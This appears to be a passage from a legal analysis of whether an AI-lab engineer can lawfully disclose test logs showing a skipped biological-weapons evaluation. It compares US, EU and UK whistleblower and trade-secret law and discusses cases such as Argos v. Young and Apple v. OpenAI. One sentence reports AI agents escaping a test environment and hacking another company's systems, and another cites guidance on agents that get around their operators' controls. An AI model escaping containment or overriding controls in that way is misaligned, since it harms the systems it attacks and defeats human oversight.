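The engineer might try to claim the immunity by sending the logs to Lab B's lawyer, since section 1833(b) protects a confidential disclosure to "an attorney" and doesn't specify whose.

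The best argument for this reading is a difference in wording. The main immunity clause covers disclosure to "an attorney", while the next paragraph of the statute lets an employee who sues for retaliation disclose the secret to "the attorney of the individual". Courts usually presume that Congress means something different when it uses different words in the same section. The immunity clause also covers disclosures for "investigating" a suspected violation, and a competitor's lawyer may well be investigating one. Before Island Industries sued Sigma for defrauding the government, for instance, Island's lawyers presumably studied what a Sigma employee had told Island.

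The requirement of confidence is the main difficulty. Lab B's lawyer owes his duties to Lab B, and the engineer's email does not by itself create a duty to keep her confidence. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, require a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed about the matter. If Lab A's test logs bear on that matter, he may have to tell Lab B about them, even though Lab B is the company Lab A most needs to keep its secrets from.

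A written agreement could partly solve this problem. Lab B could agree to let its outside lawyer keep the logs from everyone at the company, and the lawyer could promise the engineer to keep them confidential in this way. Lawyers accept similar limits in litigation. In Apple's trade secret suit against OpenAI, the defendants' lawyers agreed to produce some documents for Apple's outside lawyers only, according to Bot Mutiny's report on the court filings, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026). But in litigation the owner of the documents takes part in the arrangement, and a judge can punish anyone who breaks it. Lab A would have no say in a private agreement between the engineer and Lab B's lawyer.

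The engineer would also have to satisfy the sole purpose requirement. If she wants Lab B to learn about the skipped test and put pressure on Lab A, she has a purpose beyond reporting or investigating a violation of law. She would have a better case if her only aim were to have the lawyer pass the logs to the attorney general, but a judge would then wonder why she hadn't hired her own lawyer or written to the attorney general herself.

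Peter Menell's original reasoning also counts against her, because he designed the immunity to keep secrets away from competitors. The employees in *Unum*, *FirstEnergy* and *Christian* all gave documents to their own lawyers, so those rulings don't settle whether a competitor's lawyer would qualify.

The argument is therefore plausible for outside counsel under a strict written agreement, but weak for an in-house lawyer who advises Lab B's managers every day. Even if it succeeded, it would protect only the engineer's disclosure. A broken private promise still wouldn't be a violation of law, and Lab B would still be liable for using the logs. The engineer would gain too little from telling Lab B's lawyer instead of her own to justify the risk.

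### The concrete salesman who joined a competitor

Things went badly in *Argos USA v. Young* after a whistleblower gave documents to his lawyer and then joined a competitor. Christopher Young sold ready-mix concrete from an office in Pooler, Georgia. Argos took over the office's business in October 2011. Young's manager, Gregory Melton, had a brother, David, at a competitor, Elite Concrete. Young alleged that the brothers compared customers, prices and bids several times a week, according to The Current (2021), a Georgia news site. Gregory Melton allegedly made a similar arrangement with another company, Evans Concrete. For a biology building at Georgia Southern University, Evans bid $89 per cubic yard and Argos bid $92, so Evans won as planned.

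Young contacted the Justice Department's antitrust unit in 2011. FBI investigators gave him a recorder disguised as a car key fob, according to *Will Sneaky Georgia Bid-Rig Recordings Sink Lawsuit Defendants?* in the construction trade magazine ENR. He made more than 1,000 secret recordings over six years. He shared company documents with his lawyer, then filed a whistleblower suit on the government's behalf in April 2013.

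Investigators from three federal departments looked into his claims but didn't find enough evidence. Argos fired Young from his $137,000 job on July 7, 2016. The next day, the government gave notice that it wouldn't join his suit, and he dropped it.

He then went to work for Southeast Ready Mix, a competitor of Argos. In July 2017, Southeast and another company brought an antitrust suit against Argos and several other producers, claiming at least $50 million in lost profits and other damages. In June 2018, Argos sued Young and Southeast for misappropriation.

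Argos alleged that Young had photographed computer screens to avoid leaving an electronic trail, secretly recorded hundreds of hours of conversations and slipped documents into his bag on the day he lost his job. It also said that five of its top 11 customers from 2016 had bought no concrete from it in 2017. Young denied taking or using any trade secrets. *Big concrete makers mix it up in federal court* (Allison, 2018) quotes Southeast's lawyer, who called the suit an attempt to intimidate Young and said that "important evidence" for the antitrust case had come from him. The statement about evidence supported the view of Young as a whistleblower, but it also gave Argos a public statement that Southeast had benefited from what he knew.

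The two companies could describe the same documents in opposite ways. A list of bids can prove that companies fixed prices, but it can also help a competitor underbid them. Similarly, Lab A's test logs show both that a test is missing and how Lab A runs the others.

In June 2019, a federal court in northern Georgia refused Young's request to dismiss the trade secret claim against him. Young admitted copying documents but argued that the immunity covered him because he had given them to his lawyer to investigate violations of law and prepare the whistleblower suit. According to the law firm Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020), the judge relied on Argos's allegation that much of what Young took had nothing to do with price fixing. At that early stage, the judge couldn't conclude that Young had disclosed the documents solely for a permitted purpose.

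The firm thought the ruling was sound on the record before the court, but warned that almost any employer could defeat an early claim of immunity if all it had to do was allege that some documents were irrelevant. The firm added that Argos's delay in suing suggested that the company might not have been very worried about its information and might have sued in retaliation.

That criticism is fair, but even if Young had won on this point, the immunity would have protected him only for what he told his lawyer. If he had given anything to Southeast, Argos could still have sued him for that.

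Young turned out to be largely right about the price fixing. A grand jury indicted the Melton brothers, two other men and Evans in September 2020. In January 2021, Argos admitted taking part in the conspiracy and agreed to pay a $20 million criminal penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ready-Mix Concrete Company Admits to Fixing Prices and Rigging Bids*. The penalty was about a quarter of the business Argos did in the Savannah and Hilton Head area during the conspiracy.

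Young became the main witness at the Meltons' trial in 2024. Their lawyers attacked his motives and implied that the pricing information wasn't secret. To win a trade secret claim over prices, Argos would have needed to prove that it was. The jury convicted both brothers. Gregory Melton received 41 months in prison and David 26 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Defendants Sentenced for Long-Running Bid-Rigging Conspiracy in Georgia Concrete Industry*.

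Argos's confession didn't end its suit against Young, which was still open later in January 2021. How that suit ended is unclear. Argos North America Corp. didn't discuss it in its accounts for 2023, though it did discuss the criminal charge and two antitrust suits against it. A court dismissed the criminal charge in January 2024, after the agreement with prosecutors expired. Young was right, but he made little money from it. By early 2021, both of his own suits against Argos had failed and he had large legal bills. A later whistleblower suit was dismissed in 2023.

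Southeast also had to wait. Law360's case summary, *Southeast Ready Mix, LLC et al v. Argos North America Corp*, shows that a judge delayed the antitrust suit twice in 2019 because of the criminal investigation and closed it in March 2021. A year later, the two concrete companies asked him to reopen it because evidence was deteriorating. The court allowed four months of limited written discovery from October 2022, after which Argos understood the case to be in effect closed again. Concrete buyers who sued in November 2017 did reach a settlement with Argos, which their lawyers announced in August 2026, according to PR Newswire's *If You Purchased Ready-Mix Concrete Directly From Lafarge, Argos, Coastal, Thomas, Evans* (2026).

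If the Lab A engineer plans to move to Lab B, she should learn from Young's troubles and take nothing from Lab A with her. Lab B should hire her for her skills and let her lawyer handle her report. If Lab B later sues Lab A over the broken promise, it can ask the court to order Lab A to produce the logs.

### Files that move with staff at Apple and OpenAI

AI companies now have strong reasons to worry about what new employees bring with them. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology relatively little protection. The most prominent current example is *Apple v. Liu*, in which Apple and OpenAI accuse each other. No court has ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret, so the claims below about their conduct are allegations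 unless a court order or an admission supports them.

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware business io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, on July 10, 2026. Apple alleges that the two men took hardware secrets and used them to help OpenAI develop devices. OpenAI and both men deny this. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and OpenAI says Apple sued to slow down a competitor and discourage others from leaving, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself To Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* (2026).

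Apple says in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February, five months before suing. Such letters are useful to owners because a recipient that carries on after a specific warning will struggle to argue that it had no reason to know.

At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's account in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026). The defendants then reached an agreement with Apple, which the judge approved two days later. They promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information and not to destroy evidence. They also agreed to hand over forensic images, which are complete copies of a device's or account's contents, for Apple's expert to inspect. The agreement doesn't decide any of Apple's claims (Dispute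 Index, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*, 2026). This matters for Lab B because a competitor's expert could examine its researchers' laptops before any court has found that it did something wrong.

OpenAI's own accusation is against an employee who left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. OpenAI told Apple on October 9 that it believed he had kept confidential information. Apple says it began investigating that afternoon, found nothing by October 12, and asked for details so it could search again. OpenAI instead told the court on October 14 that he had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on his last day. It also alleged that he had presented OpenAI's product plans to Apple's senior leadership.

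OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27. Apple denies using the man to get OpenAI's information and calls the countersuit an attempt to distract from its own case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

Apple's quick search is a sensible model for a company that hears such an accusation, and its October 12 letter is a dated record of what it did. But a search for files can't resolve the allegation about the presentation. If someone describes a product plan in a meeting, the listeners may remember it without having a document. The same would be true if the Lab A engineer phoned her friend at Lab B, so Lab B would need to record who heard what, as well as who received what.

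OpenAI also complains that Apple encourages employees to work on personal devices and accounts, then prevents them from separating their files properly when they leave. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that Apple can therefore accuse "virtually any departing employee, and their new employer". Apple hasn't admitted this, but the risk exists at any company where work files end up in personal cloud storage. An engineer who leaves Lab A should ask the lab in writing how to return or delete such files before she starts at Lab B. If she has made a safety report or expects a dispute, she should speak to her lawyer before deleting anything.

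Employers can reduce these problems by limiting who can open sensitive files and by following a written procedure when someone leaves. *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) describes these measures as more important than contract terms that restrict where people may work, since California rarely enforces bans on joining a competitor. It also mentions a recent appeals court decision that revived a racketeering case against a chief executive accused of systematically poaching competitors' staff and data. A company that recruits people for the information they can bring may therefore face a racketeering claim as well as a trade secret claim.

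### What a careful recipient does

Pepsi set the best-known example of how to respond. In May 2006, a man calling himself "Dirk" wrote to the company and offered to sell confidential information from Coca-Cola. Pepsi gave the letter to Coca-Cola, which contacted the FBI. An undercover agent posed as a buyer and paid $30,000 for documents and a sample of an unreleased drink.

The source was Joya Williams, a secretary at Coca-Cola's headquarters. A jury convicted her of conspiring to steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced her to eight years in prison. Ibrahim Dimson, who had written as "Dirk", received five years. Pepsi faced no liability because it had not bought or used the secrets.

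Lab B's position would be more awkward. Williams and Dimson wanted money, whereas the engineer wants somebody to act on a safety breach. But an employee at Lab B who opens an unexpected message from Lab A can't be sure of the sender's motives, so the first steps should be the same in both cases:

1. **Stop reading.** The person who opened the message should not forward it, summarise it for colleagues or ask for more. She should write down when it arrived and how much she read.
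2. **Isolate the material.** Someone outside the research teams should move it to a place that researchers can't open. Lab B should not delete it, because Lab A could later accuse it of destroying evidence.
3. **Bring in outside counsel.** A lawyer who doesn't advise Lab B's product teams should look at only as much as he needs to identify the material. If he finds Lab A's communications with its own lawyers, he should stop, since reading them could lead a court to remove him from a later case.
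4. **Send one reply.** The lawyer should tell the engineer to send nothing more and to find her own lawyer. He represents Lab B, whose interests may conflict with hers, so he should not advise her on what to do.
5. **Protect Lab B's own research.** Anyone who read technical details should stay away from related projects while the lawyer assesses the risk. Lab B should also preserve dated records of work it had already done, in case it needs to prove independent discovery.

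Lab B then has to decide whether to return the material or refer it to the authorities. Returning the training method to Lab A through counsel is usually the right choice, because the method contains no evidence about the missing test and keeping it only exposes Lab B to risk. Counsel may need to keep a sealed record of what arrived so that Lab B can defend itself later.

Returning the logs immediately, however, could warn Lab A about a possible investigation and reveal who copied them. If the logs suggest a violation of SB 53, the outside lawyer could rely on the immunity to send them to the California attorney general in confidence. He should ask the attorney general's office what to do with any remaining copies before contacting Lab A.

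If the engineer told Lab B only that the test never happened, Lab B may have nothing to return. It can use its letter from Lab A to ask whether the promised test took place, and it ordinarily has no duty to volunteer who prompted the question. But Lab A may guess who it was. If only four people there know that the test never happened, a sudden question about it could identify the engineer almost as surely as a forwarded email. Lab B can lower that risk by asking about every test the letter covers.

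## How European and British law treat the same disclosure

In the United States, the engineer gets no immunity for sending a trade secret to Lab B, however good her reasons are. An engineer in Berlin would be covered by European trade secret law, which excuses some disclosures because of what they reveal and why someone made them, and doesn't list who may receive them. In Britain, judges consider both the reason and the recipient.

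A rule based on who receives the information is easier to follow than one based on the engineer's reasons for disclosing it. She can check whether someone is a government official before she sends anything, but she won't know whether a judge believes her reasons until afterward. A rule based on reasons can, however, cover recipients whom legislators never thought of.

### Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive

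The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, is dated June 8, 2016, four weeks after the DTSA became law. A directive sets goals that EU member states must meet through their own laws, so a German judge, for example, applies Germany's trade secrets act. The directive defines a trade secret much as American law does.

Under Article 5(b), courts must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant acted "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and "for the purpose of protecting the general public interest". This exception covers acquiring, using and disclosing a secret. Misconduct doesn't have to be illegal, so a broken voluntary commitment might count. The exception isn't limited to individuals, so Lab B could invoke it too.

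The preamble describes a narrower exception, covering disclosures that serve the public interest only insofar as they reveal "directly relevant" wrongdoing. The Lab A test logs might meet that description because they show the gap in testing, but the training method wouldn't.

The exception was controversial from the start. Abazi (2016) recounts that the European Commission paid little attention to whistleblowers in its first proposal and that the European Parliament pushed for stronger exceptions. Two German business federations called the resulting protection unduly strong in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016). The Greens/EFA group in the Parliament had the opposite complaint, that whistleblowers would have to prove they had acted in the public interest.

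The Greens were right that this is a burden, though American courts also make whistleblowers prove they qualify for immunity. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *EU Council Green Lights Trade Secrets Directive* (2016), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, expected national authorities to judge whether each disclosure was necessary. Article 5(b) doesn't mention necessity, but a judge who doubts the engineer's purpose will probably ask whether she needed to disclose so much.

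### Whether a competitor could be the recipient

Article 5(b) does not rule out disclosure to a competitor. The engineer could argue that Lab B's researchers would understand the logs immediately and could press Lab A to run the biological-weapons test before anyone misused the model. Lab A would reply that she gave its secrets to a company that could profit from them, while the public learned nothing and no authority could act.

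Her argument would be stronger if she had already gone to a regulator, sent only the lines that show the gap, and had nothing to gain from Lab B. A pending job application there would badly weaken her argument.

The wording of national law matters too. Germany's 2019 trade secrets act requires that the disclosure be suitable for protecting the general public interest, which is a more objective test than what the engineer intended. This makes the recipient important again, because a private message to one competitor usually protects the public less than a report to an authority that can order Lab A to act.

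The European Court of Human Rights also considers who received the information when it decides whether freedom of expression protects a whistleblower. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it ruled for a former PwC employee whom Luxembourg's courts had fined for giving clients' tax documents to a journalist. The court weighs the other channels available, the authenticity of the information, the whistleblower's good faith, the public interest, the harm caused and the severity of the punishment. Halet had contributed to a public debate about tax avoidance. The case gives limited help to an engineer who wrote privately to Lab B, because her message didn't contribute to a public debate.

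Lab B would need its own justification. Under Article 4(4), a recipient acts unlawfully if it knew, or should have known, that the secret came from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully. Lab B could defend passing the logs to a regulator as a way of revealing misconduct, but not copying Lab A's prompts into its own tests.

Lab B might also rely on Article 5(d), which protects "a legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law". If Lab A's letter is a contract, Lab B has a legitimate interest in knowing whether Lab A complied with it. But on a broad reading, any company that suspected a breach of contract could accept a competitor's confidential files. A judge would probably want a much narrower rule.

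### How the Whistleblower Directive narrows the choice

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, offers much firmer protection to people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they must use one of three channels:

- **Internal.** Companies with at least 50 workers must set up a confidential reporting channel.
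- **External.** A worker can go straight to a designated authority without telling her employer first. The authority must normally acknowledge her report within seven days and give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.
- **Public.** She can publish the information if she reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She can also do so immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

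A private message to Lab B fits none of these channels. Lab B isn't part of Lab A or a designated authority, and a public disclosure means putting information in the public domain. In an emergency, the directive might protect the engineer if she published the relevant logs online, where Lab B could read them, but it would not protect her if she sent the same logs only to Lab B.

If she uses a permitted channel, Article 21 protects her from far more than the American immunity does. She incurs no liability of any kind for the report, including under an NDA or trade secret law, if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She also isn't liable for obtaining the information, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking. Lab A can't remove these protections by contract, because Article 24 forbids waivers.

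Article 21 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive treats a qualifying disclosure of trade secrets as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. The authority that receives the secrets may use or disclose them only as far as needed to follow up the report. According to the preamble, the worker's motives are irrelevant. This is close to Peter Menell's approach, since protection depends on the channel and on whether the disclosure was necessary.

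The exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive remain available for disclosures outside these rules, so the engineer could invoke Article 5(b) if she told Lab B. But she would need a convincing answer when Lab A's lawyers asked why she ignored a confidential channel that would have protected her. She would also have to deal separately with her NDA, because the Trade Secrets Directive does not affect contract law.

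### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act. Koivula and Koch write in an overview for potential whistleblowers that this protection begins on August 2, 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus has since postponed certain rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Sorainen, but those rules don't concern whistleblowers.

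Koivula and Koch warned that some member states might be slow to update their whistleblower laws. Germany acted just in time, with a law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, that added AI Act violations to the German whistleblower act from July 29.

The AI Act makes the Lab A engineer's case easier in one respect, because skipping the biological-weapons test might violate the act even if Lab A had never promised to run it. The act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, including chemical and biological incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

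The duties apply to providers that put their models on the EU market. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the law would protect a worker who reports a risk that arises only from a model's use inside the company.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, launched its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* on November 24, 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all the reports, and the office needs a whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, isn't a neutral reviewer because it advised the office on the tool's policies. It also acknowledges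 that it can't verify the protections in practice.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the Whistleblower Directive, a person who reports to an EU body qualifies for protection on the same conditions as someone who reports to a national authority. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection and to pass cases to the AI Office if necessary.

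Lab B can also complain to the AI Office in limited circumstances. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints from any person or company about certain AI systems, but not about the duties of general-purpose model providers, which are at issue here. Lab B could complain about those duties only if it had built a product on Lab A's model. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires such companies to identify themselves and explain their complaint. Using either channel would not excuse Lab B for obtaining the logs improperly.

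### The British requirement of a proper interest

Britain implemented the Trade Secrets Directive in 2018, before it left the EU, but its regulations rely on the existing law of confidence to decide whether a disclosure is unlawful. Under that law, judges can excuse a breach of confidence if the disclosure was in the public interest.

The leading case is *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (decided in 1967, reported in 1968). A laundry company's sales manager resigned, took confidential documents and gave them to a newspaper. He said the company had failed to register a price-fixing agreement as the law required. The Court of Appeal refused to strike out his defence, but did not decide whether he would win at trial.

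Earlier judges had excused employees who disclosed crimes and frauds. Lord Denning extended the exception to other misconduct that ought to come out in the public interest, and he rejected an older suggestion that it covered only wrongs still being planned. But he thought the recipient should have a proper interest in the information, as the police do in a crime or the registrar of price agreements did in an unregistered agreement. He accepted that even the press might be a proper recipient for information about some kinds of misconduct.

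Lab B's best claim to a proper interest would be that Lab A had deceived it. Denning drew on *Gartside v Outram* (1856), which held that an employee had no duty to keep quiet about his employer's fraud on its customers. If Lab A told Lab B that it had run the test, Lab B would resemble one of those customers. The deception might justify telling Lab B that the test never happened, and perhaps showing it the log lines that prove it. It wouldn't justify sending the prompts or the training method, because Lab B can learn that Lab A lied without them.

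The argument is weaker if Lab A merely broke its promise. Lab B would still have an interest in the truth, but it could ask Lab A directly or sue over the letter if it is a contract.

British judges don't always require evidence of misconduct before they allow someone to disclose confidential information. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), two former employees gave a newspaper documents that cast doubt on a device the police used to measure drivers' blood alcohol. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because inaccurate readings might lead to innocent people being convicted. An engineer could use the same reasoning to justify reporting a dangerous model whose developer had broken no law, a disclosure the American immunity wouldn't cover.

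### When a British worker could tell a rival

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers in Great Britain from dismissal and other retaliation for "protected disclosures". Section 43J voids an NDA to the extent that it would prevent such a disclosure. The act contains no express immunity from a trade secret claim, but a judge who found that the disclosure was protected would have a good reason to excuse the breach of confidence.

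The worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to someone's health or safety. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2001), an appeal tribunal held that a legal obligation can come from a contract. So Lab A's broken promise to Lab B could count if the letter is binding, and a serious danger could count even if Lab A broke no promise.

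The act then sets different conditions for different recipients. A worker qualifies most easily by telling the employer or a lawyer. A worker who reports to a "prescribed person", a regulator on an official list, must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the failure falls within that regulator's remit.

Section 43C is the clearest legal basis for disclosing to a rival. A worker can report to another person or company if she reasonably believes that the failure relates solely or mainly to their conduct, or to something for which they have legal responsibility. Suppose Lab A tests Lab B's model and finds that it gives dangerous biological advice, but managers at Lab A keep quiet. The engineer could tell Lab B, because the problem is Lab B's. Section 43C wouldn't help her tell Lab B about the missing test at Lab A, because that is mainly Lab A's own failure.

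For that, she would need section 43G, which covers other recipients under stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not act for personal gain. She must also meet one of these conditions:

- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she does so.
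- No prescribed person covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that her employer would probably hide or destroy evidence if she told it.

Finally, telling this recipient must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal must consider who the recipient is, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer or regulator has done about any earlier report. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", section 43H removes the three alternative conditions, but the tribunal must still pay particular attention to the recipient's identity.

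The engineer's case would probably be strongest if she had told Lab A's managers about the missing test and been ignored, then told a regulator that did nothing for months. Lab B is about to connect Lab A's model to a system that designs proteins, and would stop if it knew, so she tells Lab B's head of safety that the test never happened. A tribunal could reasonably find that Lab B was a sensible recipient because it could prevent the harm. If Lab B were only a competitor with strong views about safety, she would struggle to explain why she hadn't kept pressing the authorities. Attaching the logs would make her case harder, and attaching the training method would probably ruin it.

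### An American employee who reports to Brussels

The AI Office accepts reports from people outside the EU, so the engineer could submit the logs from San Francisco. This would be riskier than sending them to the California attorney general, because the American immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials. If Lab A sued her under the DTSA, Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive wouldn't bind an American judge.

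Travelling first wouldn't solve the problem, because Section 1837 extends the federal trade secret chapter to conduct abroad by American citizens and permanent residents, and to cases where someone commits part of the offence in the United States. Sending the logs through an American lawyer may not work either. The immunity covers her disclosure to the lawyer, but the lawyer would still be disclosing the logs to a foreign official at the AI Office.

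She would also lack job protection. According to Koivula and Koch, the EU's retaliation rules apply only if EU law governs the work relationship. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to foreign regulators either. AIWI suggests that some American employees might get protection through the SEC's whistleblower program if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and it wouldn't extend the trade secret immunity to disclosures to the AI Office.

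A safer plan would be to give the logs to an American official and point the AI Office only to Lab A's public documents. If her lawyer thinks the NDA risk is acceptable, she could also tell the office which records to demand from Lab A.

An engineer in Berlin could have the reverse problem if she downloads the logs from a server in California, because Lab A might argue that part of her conduct took place in the United States and sue her there. The parties could then dispute whether American law applies, even if European law fully protects her report.

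### The Lab A example in three cities

Suppose Lab A employs the same engineer in San Francisco, Berlin or London under a local contract. She reasonably believes the missing test violates whichever AI law applies to Lab A, and she takes only files she is allowed to open.

| What she discloses | San Francisco | Berlin | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs to a domestic authority | Immune from trade secret claims if she meets the conditions. SB 53 may also override her NDA. | No liability, even under her NDA, if she reasonably believes the logs are necessary to reveal the breach. | Protected if the authority is a prescribed person for this kind of failure. |
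| Logs to the EU AI Office | No federal immunity and no EU job protection. | The same conditions as for a domestic authority. | Possible under section 43G or 43H if going to Brussels was reasonable. |
| Only the fact of the missing test, to Lab B | Probably no trade secret claim, but a typical NDA forbids it. | Probably no trade secret claim, but no whistleblower protection either, so the NDA is still a risk. | Possible if Lab B can prevent serious harm and other routes have failed. |
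| Logs to Lab B | No immunity. | Uncertain under Article 5(b), and no whistleblower protection. | Difficult to justify unless Lab B needs them to prevent serious harm. |
| Training method to Lab B | No immunity, with the greatest liability. | Almost certainly unlawful, because it reveals no wrongdoing. | Almost certainly unlawful, because Lab B has no proper interest in it. |

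## Reporting to a regulator or a court, and what other labs then learn

Wherever she works, the engineer is safest if she reports to a domestic authority. Suppose that in December 2026 her lawyer sends the test logs, in confidence, to the California attorney general. Suppose also that Lab A had promised to run the biological-weapons test in its published framework as well as in its letter to Lab B, so skipping the test violates SB 53. Her report could lead to a penalty for Lab A, but Lab B, which may have relied on the promise, might never learn of the report.

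### Who can receive a report

| Recipient | Problems it handles | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Violations of SB 53 and other state laws | Demand documents and sue |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Review reports, pass them to other agencies and summarise them once a year |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | False statements to investors | Demand documents, sue for penalties and pay awards to whistleblowers |
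| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deception of customers | Demand documents and obtain orders against the deception, but usually no fine for a first violation |
| Justice Department | Fraud and other federal crimes, and false claims for government money | Investigate through a grand jury, prosecute and sue |
| Federal AI standards center at NIST | Technical safety problems | Test models by agreement with labs and write voluntary guidance |

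The attorney general is the obvious choice for reporting a violation of SB 53, because no one else can sue for the act's penalties. A covered employee can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority. SB 53 guarantees monthly updates only to people who report inside the company, so it doesn't require the attorney general to tell the engineer what happens next.

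The Office of Emergency Services (OES) runs a reporting channel that Lab B could also use. SB 53 requires OES to accept reports of critical safety incidents from "a frontier developer or a member of the public". The portal is running, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites both groups to report confidentially. A report must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

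A researcher at Lab B can therefore report an incident at Lab A as a member of the public. Lab B can also report it as a company. If Lab B is a frontier developer, OES may then have to review the report, because under the California Legislature's text OES "shall" review reports from frontier developers but only "may" review reports from the public. Legislators were probably thinking of developers that report their own incidents, so OES might not accept that reading. Lab B should also leave Lab A's secrets out of the form, because a company can't claim the federal immunity. It could safely report something it observed itself, such as Lab A's model attacking Lab B's servers.

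The portal is less useful for the engineer, because a skipped test isn't a critical safety incident. Even when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OES also isn't among the recipients listed in SB 53's retaliation rules, so if the engineer wants to report a danger that breaks no law, she should go to the attorney general or a federal authority instead.

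The federal government has begun to build its own reporting channels. In October 2026, NIST's AI center, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for labs. One is to notify the government when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around its operator's controls. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the guidance also sets up channels for reporting near misses. A White House task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a process for labs to report breaches and hacks.

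All of this applies to labs that report on themselves. The immunity would also let an engineer show the logs to a scientist at NIST, but NIST can't punish Lab A, so the scientist could do little except refer the engineer to someone who can.

A provision of SB 53 could give the voluntary practices legal force. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. An employee who reported the failure would be reporting a suspected violation of law. But the federal document doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could receive less information.

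### Why officials may have to keep quiet

Federal trade secret law doesn't stop the attorney general from telling Lab B what the logs contain. Section 1833(a) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body, so the limits on what the attorney general can share come from other laws.

The main restriction on federal officials is section 1905 of Title 18, often called the Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authorization commits a crime and faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of her job. The section also covers a company's processes, operations and "style of work", which makes it broader than the DTSA's definition of a trade secret, so a cautious SEC lawyer might hesitate to tell Lab B even that the test never happened.

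Lab B could ask for the file under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It also lets an agency withhold records if releasing them could interfere with an investigation. If the agency decided to release the file, Lab A could sue to stop it. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed companies to bring such suits.

California has a similar rule for AI reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. It lets the attorney general and OES pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but doesn't list competitors as recipients. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

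An exemption lets an agency refuse a records request but doesn't by itself forbid disclosure. Under California's public records law, though, an agency that shows an exempt record to one member of the public generally can't withhold it from others. If the attorney general voluntarily gave Lab B the logs, every other lab and newspaper could request them too. A sensible official wouldn't take that risk with a file that describes how to test a model for biological-weapons knowledge.

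### What Lab B can lawfully learn

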